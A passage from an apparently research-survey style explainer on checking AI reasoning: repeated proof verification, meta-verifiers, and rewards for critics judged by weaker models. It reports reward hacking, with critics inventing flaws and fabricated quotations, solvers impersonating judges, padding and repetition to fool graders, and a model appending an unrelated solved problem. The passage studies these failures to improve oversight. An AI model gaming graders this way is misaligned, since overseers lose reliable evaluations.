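DeepSeek relied on repeated checks in competitions too. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones using the reported flaws. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts then graded the best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from China's 2024 olympiad, both gold-medal results. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American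 undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

The system fully solved 20 of these 24 problems, and its proof for each one passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the model typically found genuine flaws in its own proofs. That is encouraging, but four problems are too few to show how often a wrong proof passes the checks.

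If one check finds a certain flaw with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent checks finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one check finds the flaw | Chance that 64 independent checks find it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 6% |

So 64 checks catch nearly all flaws that a single check finds 10% of the time, but miss more than half of those that a single check finds 1% of the time. Catching 99% of the harder-to-find flaws would take 459 checks.

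Even these figures are too optimistic if the checks share blind spots. Suppose each check has a 0.2 chance of finding any given flaw in one half of all flaws, and no chance of finding those in the other half. The average chance is still 0.1, but 64 checks now find only 50% of flaws, and running more would not help. If each check instead has a 0.1 chance of finding any given flaw in a tenth of all flaws and never finds the rest, the average is 0.01, and 64 checks find 10% of flaws instead of 47%.

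*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calculates how much to trust an answer that has passed every check. Let α be the chance that one check passes a particular flawed proof. If correct proofs always pass, then passing k checks multiplies the odds that a proof is wrong by E[αᵏ], the average of αᵏ over all flawed proofs. For a proof that starts with even odds of being correct, passing 64 independent checks with α = 0.9 raises those odds to about 850 to 1. If the checker is blind to half of all flaws, the odds for the same proof can never exceed 2 to 1, however many checks it passes. The paper calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling.

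There is good evidence that real checkers have such blind spots. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a checker for university-level proofs that rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs in a single run. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run accepted it. If the runs' errors had been independent, the eight runs would have caught more than 99.99% of the flawed proofs, but they caught 85.0%. About two thirds of the flawed proofs that got past one run therefore got past all eight.

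Because of the same dependence, being stricter made the checker reject few additional correct proofs. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, but would have fallen to 19% if the runs had been independent.

Using different models as checkers helps, but less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers also repeated each other much more than human referees did.

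A model may be especially bad at catching its own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. In DeepSeek's competition runs, the same model wrote and checked the proofs.

Averaging repeated grades doesn't correct leniency either. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on a set of hard olympiad problems, 64 times each. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this grader was trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method. Its average grade was 73.8 out of 100, which was 11.9 points above the human rating. Another way of combining the 64 grades gave 57.7, which was 4.2 points below the human rating.

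### The Nemotron olympiad system

NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), shows in more detail what unanimous checks miss. It followed DeepSeek's cycle of writing, checking and rewriting proofs, and accepted a proof only if two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model each gave it full marks eight times.

They tested this rule on 300 proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies to decide which ones were correct.

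| Rule for accepting a proof | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 8 of 8 checks | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Second version, 8 of 8 checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both versions, 16 of 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both versions, at least 14 of 16 checks | 17.0% | 59.4% |

On its own, the second version accepted eight flawed proofs, six of which the first version rejected. Adding a checker that missed different errors was therefore useful. A third, more permissive version added nothing because it rejected only two of the accepted proofs, and both were correct.

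Requiring unanimity makes the system reject four out of five correct proofs. That mostly causes a delay here, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and can still win. The rule would be too strict for a supervisor with only one answer to judge.

The 1.1% can also be falsely reassuring. The strict rule accepted only 25 proofs, and two of those (8%) didn't get full marks from the jury. One had a small formal gap. The other used an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer. The three versions had given both proofs full marks in all 24 checks.

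At the IMO, the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own checkers had estimated about 32 points during the contest, and the jury of outside models later gave about the same estimate. Both gave too much credit on the same two problems, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot. The two-point error is small, but comparing the two AI estimates would not have revealed it.

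Moshkov and colleagues also dropped the reward for honest self-assessment, setting its weight to 0 and the weight of the proof's score to 1. They kept meta-verification only as training data, in 52,016 of the 414,890 examples used for one version of the model. They don't compare training with and without the self-assessment reward, so it may have been useful, but it evidently wasn't necessary for a gold medal in 2026.

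### Comparing the checker's reasons with an expert's

DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to decide for itself whether a reported flaw is real. Kong and colleagues instead give their meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, an expert's notes on the proof and have it judge how well the checker's analysis matches them. An exact match earns 1, a basic match 0.75, a poor match 0.5 and a wrong verdict 0.

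One proof in their collection tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It proves that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle, but not that one exists. The expert marked this gap as a fatal error in step 9 and noted a harmless sign error in step 5. A checker that rejects the proof only because of the sign error reaches the right verdict and identifies a real error, but misses the fatal one. The expert's notes allow the meta-verifier to detect this omission.

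So this method measures coverage as well as validity. Grading this way is also easy, as the meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Contractors at OpenAI and researchers at the BMJ had likewise agreed much more when they had known flaws to compare with a critique. But an expert must first find the flaws in every proof, so the method can't directly supervise work that is too hard for experts.

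The notes show how often models reject a proof without fully understanding what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% once its reasons counted. Even a poor match earns half credit, so at least about half of its correct rejections must have missed something relevant or added something false. The 11 models tested dropped by an average of 12.3 points.

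Kong and colleagues also tested whether rewarding good reasons improves verdicts. On 94 new proofs, a checker trained only on verdicts rejected 67.3% of the flawed ones, and one trained with the meta-verifier's grades rejected 72.1%. Both accepted nearly the same share of correct proofs. This is more promising than DeepSeek's result, where verdicts didn't improve, but with so few proofs the difference could easily be chance. Adding repaired, correct proofs to the training data had a much larger effect on the balance between accepting flawed proofs and rejecting correct ones.

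### Boxes instead of explanations

In image checking, a simple rule can replace the meta-verifier. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained checkers to decide whether an image matches a text description and, if not, to draw a box around the error. The reward for the box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. For example, two 10 × 10 boxes offset horizontally by 5 units share 50 square units and cover 150, so the reward is 0.33.

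The boxes worked about as well as written explanations graded by another model. One checker's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and to 67.0% with explanations. Calculating the reward took 0.021 milliseconds for a box and 20.2 milliseconds for an explanation, and each training step was about a fifth shorter with boxes.

Zhang and colleagues say that boxes inherently prevent reward hacking. No wording can make an overlap rule accept a bad box, and drawing one huge box doesn't help because it increases the total area. But a box shows only where the error is, so a checker still gets full marks if it boxes a six-fingered hand for being the wrong colour. The rule also needs a correct box for every flawed training image.

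Zhang and colleagues also question DeepSeek's decision to multiply the rewards. If the checker gets the verdict wrong, the product is 0 however good the explanation, so a weak checker gets little training in explaining. They instead trained verdicts and boxes as separate tasks, which raised the same checker's accuracy only slightly, from 67.1% to 68.0%. Separating the rewards also partly restores the fault DeepSeek set out to fix, because a lucky verdict again earns its full reward even if the explanation is wrong.

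### Critiques as training data

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used critiques of checks only to prepare training data for a later checker. A model judged each step of a mathematical solution, criticised its own judgements, and merged the judgements and criticisms into a corrected check. As an alternative, the team had the model check a solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step.

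Voting on steps worked best. A checker trained on the results of the votes had an F1 score of 67.5 on a test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand. The votes matched their labels 89% of the time, and single checks matched them 76% of the time.

Adding a critique to a vote on the overall verdict raised F1 from 66.6 to 66.9 for one kind of checker and lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 for another. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with people, critiquing critiques also did little better than voting among them. But the model here was criticising its own work without being trained to, whereas DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on expert grades.

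Preparing the data in advance helps because no model is being rewarded for winning the votes while they are collected. When Rahman and colleagues used votes directly as rewards, the model being trained learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and its performance collapsed after 150 steps. Their trained checker gave more stable rewards, but it also needed strict rules on format. Without them, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the checker gave it full marks for that problem.

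## Critics trained to win over a weaker judge

DeepSeek rewarded its checker when a second model confirmed the flaws the checker reported. A simpler scheme rewards a critic for persuading a judge that an answer is wrong, without grading the critique itself. At Google DeepMind, a critic trained this way kept a weaker judge accurate for longer and led to slightly better solutions, but only after researchers limited the length of its critiques. Without a limit, it learned to persuade the judge almost every time. Critics rewarded for matching human critiques have less incentive to invent flaws, but they have also learned to exploit their graders.

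### One model as solver and critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards instead of people. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not change during training, so the model could keep exploiting any weakness it found. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

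Each round had four steps:

1. The model, acting as solver, wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as critic, read the solution and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic's reward depends on the verdict, not on whether the critique is true. When a solution is correct, a critic that confirms it gets close to 0, while one that invents a convincing flaw gets close to 1.

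In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie and compare it to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. Developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critiques, so they mainly care whether the solver improves. That is reasonable for training a solver, but a supervisor who wants to rely on the critiques needs them to be true.

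For comparison, the team trained a solver with no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. They trained another solver by rewarding it for matching the known answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

### How long the judge stayed accurate

The team measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

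MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts. The table shows three invented judges, each grading 100 answers, 75 of which are correct.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts | MCC |
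|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Fooled by the solver | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 79% | 0.34 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 60% | 0.42 |

The judge fooled by the solver still gives the right verdict 79% of the time, largely because most answers are correct. Its MCC shows how poorly it separates right answers from wrong ones.

In the experiment without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's reward kept rising even as its accuracy declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

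| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain of two points is modest and comes from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic really raised the peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

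The results after the peak matter more. As training continued, accuracy fell without a critic but held up with one. A developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

Without a critic, the solver also learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop this habit, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

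### What the critic learned

Some of what the critic learned was useful, such as pointing out steps the solver had skipped. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

Instructions to be honest didn't prevent this. Kenton and colleagues told one version of the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Training produced the same adversarial behaviour in both.

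In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost all problems. The judge favoured long texts, as people did when they graded padded reviews at NeurIPS. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This probably happened because a solver that loses whatever it writes can't learn which of its solutions are better.

The team fixed this by penalising critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again, though the solver's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

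A 150-word limit keeps the critic from fully explaining some real flaws, and it removes only one way to fool the judge. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including made-up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique kept this judge accurate for longer, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

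In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic against a weaker judge. Their critic learned to write harsh, spurious critiques, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, though the solver's accuracy still rose.

Better answers from the solver don't show that the critiques are any good. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. A correct solution still gets ten times as much reward on average, so the solver has a reason to get the answer right. But anyone who trusted the judge would reject nine out of ten correct solutions.

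The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training, and capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens (words or parts of words). But DeepMind got a similar result when it told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, the judge's verdicts got worse, and the solver improved about as much as usual.

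### Convincing the judge of the truth

Perhaps the critic bluffed because it couldn't tell which solutions were wrong. To find out, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the known answers in two different ways:

- *Judging.* The critic earned a reward when its own verdict on the solution was right.
- *Convincing.* The critic earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the right verdict after reading the critique.

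The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent to provide clear feedback.

The judge's inconsistency alone could slow learning a great deal. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, and a clearer critique would raise this to 84%. Even the average of eight votes would vary by about 14 percentage points from one critique to the next, so it would take roughly 100 critiques of each kind to show reliably that the clearer ones earn more reward. A critic rewarded for its own verdict doesn't have this problem, because each verdict is checked against a known answer.

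The judge's task also made persuasion harder. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a critic could point out a real error in the reasoning without showing whether the answer was right. The judge would then have to work out the answer itself, and on its own it solved only about 67% of the problems.

These explanations are untested. Unlike the critic in the main experiment, this one had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Still, the trial shows that a critic can correctly assess a solution without being able to convince a weaker judge.

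### When a critique helps a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested critiques without training any model to win. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it could agree or disagree with the answer and explain why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the first copy's defense of its own answer.

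Critiques raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, critiques made almost no difference. The score is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong ones.

The successful pairings were the ones in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one, a program was supposed to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The critic pointed out that the sum must be at least 2n − 1 and that the program mishandled the case n = 3, s = 3. The judge confirmed that the minimum sum for n = 3 is 5 and rejected the program.

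In one of the failures, the critic correctly reported that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge dismissed this on the mistaken grounds that the program handled n = 0 separately. Elasky and colleagues found that the share of this judge's correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67% when it was given only the answer to 16% when it was also given a critique. The critique seems to have replaced the judge's own checking.

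Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested whether an optimised critic helps more than an ordinary one. They approximated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critique of each solution prevented this. Replacing that critique with the most damaging of ten made essentially no difference.

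DeepMind found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than no critic and sometimes did worse. The results may differ because a solver in training eventually learns to get past a fixed critic, while choosing among existing solutions applies too little pressure for this to happen. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility. Its test covered only 28 questions and couldn't reveal tricks that work on every question. Such tricks may be the easiest for a model to learn, because the same weakness in a judge can apply to every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

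People may be better judges than weak models, but the evidence is limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse, falling from 85.3% to 78.9%. The human result is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and nobody had trained the debaters to win over these readers.

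### Rewarding quality instead of persuasion

A developer can reward a critic for the quality of its critique instead of for the judge's verdict on the answer. This changes the conditions under which lying earns the critic more reward than honesty. Suppose an invented flaw fools the grader with probability p. The table shows the critic's average reward, assuming the grader makes no other mistakes and gives full marks for correctly finding nothing wrong.

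| Answer | What the critic does | Reward for persuasion | Reward for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Confirms it | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Invents a flaw | p | p |
| Wrong, but the critic can't find the flaw | Reports no flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the critic can't find the flaw | Invents a flaw | p | p |

If a critic is rewarded for persuasion, it gets nothing for being honest about a correct answer, so lying is worthwhile even if it rarely works. Rewarding quality removes that incentive. But if the critic can tell that an answer is wrong and can't find the flaw, inventing one raises its reward under both schemes. The critic can also raise its reward by exploiting how the grader measures quality, as happened when researchers used human critiques as the standard.

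### Too many points, then the same points again

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a January 2026 study from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained critics to criticise two answers and pick the better one. Developers usually reward such a critic only for its pick, which it can get right half the time by guessing. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct picks. The researchers therefore added a bonus when the critique's main points matched those of a human critique.

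A reference critique made grading much easier. The team labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and tested whether AI graders could reproduce the labels. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those in a human's critique. The sample is small, but known flaws had similarly helped graders at OpenAI and the BMJ.

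The critics still found ways to exploit this grader. The researchers first rewarded the critic for covering the human's points. It learned to make far too many points, and its reward rose while its performance on separate tests fell. Switching to F1 removed the benefit of listing everything, but in longer training runs the critic began repeating identical criticisms. Its critiques became excessively long, and its reward rose while its picks got worse.

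An invented example shows how both tricks can work. The human critique makes four points, and the grader counts every repetition as another match.

| Critique | Points made | Matches counted | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 3 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.57 |
| Lists everything | 20 | 4 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Lists everything and makes each matching point ten times | 56 | 40 | 100% | 71% | 0.83 |

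The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first. This was an easy fix because anyone who read the critiques could see the trick. A critic that learned to misstate technical details plausibly would be much harder to catch.

Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a model to predict the bonus for answers without them. When they froze this model, it gradually became less accurate as the critic changed, much as DeepMind's frozen judge did. It stayed accurate when they updated it throughout training on the answers that had human critiques.

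### A checklist for each critique

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replaced the overall comparison with a checklist. One model learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of two particular answers should make. Another model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with these labels, the score is

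Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Repeating a point doesn't help, because each point on the list has only one label. The critic also gets no credit for its critique unless it picks the better answer.

But the formula doesn't count points that aren't on the list. If the critic adds three invented flaws unrelated to the five key points, its score is still 0.67. Counting them as errors would reduce its precision to 3/7 and its F1 to 0.5. The reward's "precision" therefore doesn't measure the validity of the whole critique, and the critic could again have an incentive to make too many points.

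There was no sign of that in the experiments. The critiques were about as long as those produced by other training methods. In one set of tests, 17.1% of correct picks came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when the researchers removed the keypoint reward. GPT-5.5 measured this by comparing the critiques with human ones, so the critic's improvement wasn't limited to its own grader's standards. But Li and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, and Alibaba's critic started repeating itself only late in training.

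*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to train a small model to criticise research papers. GPT-5.4 wrote a separate grading rubric for each training example, based partly on mistakes in the small model's earlier attempts. It also gave most of the rewards and scored the final criticisms.

| Training | GPT-5.4's overall score for the criticisms |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.4 |
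| Reinforcement learning with one fixed rubric | 60.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with GPT-5.4's direct grades | 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a rubric for each example | 69.3 |

Specific rubrics worked best, though some of the gain may come from learning which criticisms GPT-5.4 rates highly. Human annotators preferred the trained model's criticisms to GPT-5.1's in 55.1% of comparisons overall (counting ties as half), but only 49.6% on technical accuracy. So the criticisms seem to have become more specific and useful without becoming more correct than those of a strong general model.

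In other tests, 28% of the trained model's outputs contained a technical error. When the researchers asked about a weakness that a paper didn't have, the model correctly reported nothing in 78.3% of 360 cases. Its training had included no such cases, so adding some might help. The model made 1.24 criticisms per query, down from 1.74 before reinforcement learning and slightly below the 1.37 in the reference reviews. Ma and colleagues see this drop as better focus, but some of the missing criticisms may have been valid.

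### How much protection quality grades give

Grading critiques on their quality protects against the incentive to attack every answer, but only as far as the grader can recognise a good critique. The grader in the Alibaba study had a human critique to compare with, and the critic still fooled it with repetition. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no such reference. More detailed criteria don't remove the problem either. According to research cited in *RubricArmor* (2026), models can learn to meet the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their work declines.

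*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this. During training, the developer regularly grades outputs with both the grader that sets the rewards and a stronger model from a different family. If one grader is always more generous by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the gap grows, the model is probably learning to please the grader that sets its rewards. The stronger grader can also be wrong, and one may not exist for the hardest answers.

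None of these experiments trained the same critic on the same task with both kinds of reward, so they can't show how much difference the reward makes. DeepMind's set-up could test this with the solver frozen. One critic would receive a reward of 1 − r, and another would be rewarded for how well it matched an expert's list of flaws. Experts could then count the real and invented flaws in each critic's reports on new solutions, including solutions with no flaws.

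## Grading a critique by the revision it produces

Rewarding a critic for persuading a judge creates an incentive to invent flaws, while rewarding it for matching human critiques requires people to write those critiques first. A developer can avoid both problems by giving the critique to the model that wrote the answer and checking whether the revised answer is better. This method has produced useful critics, mostly on questions with known answers. But the quality of the revision also depends on the model that makes it, and the answer may improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. In the most direct comparison of rewards, a judge that read the critique and the revision together gave the best results.

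### From correct revisions to a reward

The reward takes five steps. The "author" here is the model that writes and revises the answer.

1. The author answers a question.
2. The critic writes a critique of the answer.
3. The author revises the answer n times, starting from the same critique each time.
4. An answer key, a test program or a judge finds that k of the n revisions are correct.
5. The critic's reward is k/n.

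Suppose a shop cuts an $80 price by 25% and then adds 10% tax. The author subtracts 15% and answers $68, but the right answer is $66. In one critique, the critic explains that the tax applies to the reduced price. Three of the author's four revisions are then correct, so the reward is 0.75. In another, the critic falsely claims that 25% of 80 is 25. Only one of the four revisions is then correct, so the reward is 0.25. The critic rightly calls the answer wrong in both critiques, so a reward for the verdict alone would be the same for both.

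DeepSeek used a meta-verifier to deal with this problem. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses revisions instead. A "second-order rollout" is a set of critiques of one answer. The critic gets 0.7 for a correct verdict, plus 0.7 × k/n if it called the answer wrong or 0.1 × k/n if it called the answer right. In the shop example, the good critique gets 0.7 + 0.525 = 1.225 and the bad one gets 0.7 + 0.175 = 0.875.

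The revision reward is noisy, especially when there are few revisions. Yang and colleagues used only one per critique to save computation. If a good critique leads to a correct revision 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, then with a single revision of each, the good critique scores higher only 56% of the time, the two tie 38% of the time, and the bad one scores higher 6% of the time. Even so, adding the revision reward improved the model's verdicts and its own answers on mathematics problems.

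The formula also rewards some false alarms. If the critic attacks a correct answer and the author ignores the critique, every revision is correct and the critic earns 0.7, nearly as much as the 0.8 for approving the answer. Suppose the critic is 80% sure that an answer is right, and the author never abandons a right answer, fixes 30% of wrong answers after a complaint, and fixes none without a complaint. Attacking then earns 0.74 on average, while approving earns 0.64.

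### What the author contributes

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a capable author may repair an answer whatever the critique says, and a weak author may fail to act on a good critique. Suppose a strong author gets seven of eight revisions right after a useless critique, and a weak author gets two of eight right after an excellent one. Graded by the share of correct revisions, the useless critique scores 0.875 and the excellent one 0.25. If the strong author would also have got seven right without a critique, and the weak author none, the useless critique added nothing and the excellent one added 0.25.

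Comparing critiques of the same answer, with the same author revising it each time, removes much of this unfairness. But if the author succeeds after every critique, or fails after every one, the critic learns nothing from the comparison.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues measured how much the critic and the author each contribute to a revision by replacing one or the other with a larger model on 1,000 writing tasks. An AI judge rated the larger critics' critiques higher in all five comparisons, but the revised texts gained only 0.02 to 0.15 points more on a ten-point scale. When a larger author revised the same text from the same critique, the text gained 0.31 to 0.56 points more.

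One of their examples suggests why. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic recommended a few local changes, such as adding a rival. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge scored the larger critic's advice higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the author followed it far less faithfully (3.50 against 8.75).

The revision shows how useful a critique is to a particular author, not whether the critique is true. A critic that points out that a medical trial had no control group has found a fatal flaw, but may earn nothing for it because rewriting can't fix the trial. A critic can also earn the full reward without naming any flaw, by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues made this harder by telling their critics not to rewrite the response.

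### Cautious critics and aggressive critics

The choice of reward also affects how readily a critic asks for changes. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on school mathematics problems with three rewards that depended only on whether the author's two answers were correct.

| First answer → revision | Correct revision | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
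| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made critics too cautious. Authors kept more of their right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. Their similar effects make sense, because for any given first answer the two rewards differ only by a constant. The third reward made critics aggressive, so authors repaired more wrong answers but still abandoned too many right ones.

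Suppose the critic thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, and asking for a change turns a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, 40% of the time. Under the first reward, leaving the answer alone earns 0.70 on average and asking for a change earns 0.54. Under the third reward, leaving it alone earns 0.14 and asking for a change earns 0.20.

With each of the three rewards, critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic first on verdicts alone, then on verdicts and revisions together. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02% on familiar kinds of task and 5.70% on unfamiliar ones. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both verdicts and revisions. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier project on code, ran the revised programs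 to see whether the critic had helped.

A critique's grade also depends on how readily the model that wrote the answer changes it. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models stock feedback that challenged their answers to science questions, endorsed them or asked for another check. On biology questions, this feedback led the large model Qwen3-max to correct 4.65% of its answers and change 6.98% from right to wrong. A critique given to such a model can look harmful because the model abandons correct answers too easily.

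Xu and colleagues trained the model that writes and revises the answer, rather than the critic. Rewarding a 9-billion-parameter model for a correct final answer barely increased the accuracy it gained from feedback, from 0.11 points before training to 0.17 after, because it corrected more wrong answers but also made about as many more right answers wrong. The gain rose to 6.43 points when they put more emphasis on the second answer in training and used four separate rewards: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for making a right answer wrong. Adding another model to consolidate the final answer raised the gain to 8.97 points, but that model also reasoned about the question again, so the extra gain may not come from better handling of criticism.

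### Three rewards for writing tasks

Stories and research reports have no answer key. For these tasks, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter critics with three different rewards, all from the same AI judge, gpt-oss-120b:

- *Critique only.* The judge rates the critique on six criteria, including whether it is specific, faithful to the text and focused on important problems. It doesn't see the revision.
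- *Revision only.* The judge compares the original with the revision without seeing the critique. The critic gets 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.
- *Joint.* The judge sees everything and gives a score from 1 to 10. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the author followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved.

The first column of results shows how much one revision improved the author's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. The other columns show the author's scores after training on revisions that the judge preferred to the originals.

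| Source of critiques | Gain from one revision | Writing tasks | Creative texts | Key points covered in research reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original author) | – | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93% |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 1.49 | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46% |
| Critic trained on critique only | 1.90 | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19% |
| Critic trained on revision only | 2.11 | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37% |
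| Critic trained on joint score | 2.78 | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21% |

The joint score did best on every measure. Grading the revision instead of the critique brought no consistent benefit, since the revision-only critic did slightly better on writing tasks and research reports but worse on creative texts. Training the critic and the author in alternation, so that the critic could adapt as the author improved, raised the writing score further, to 76.72.

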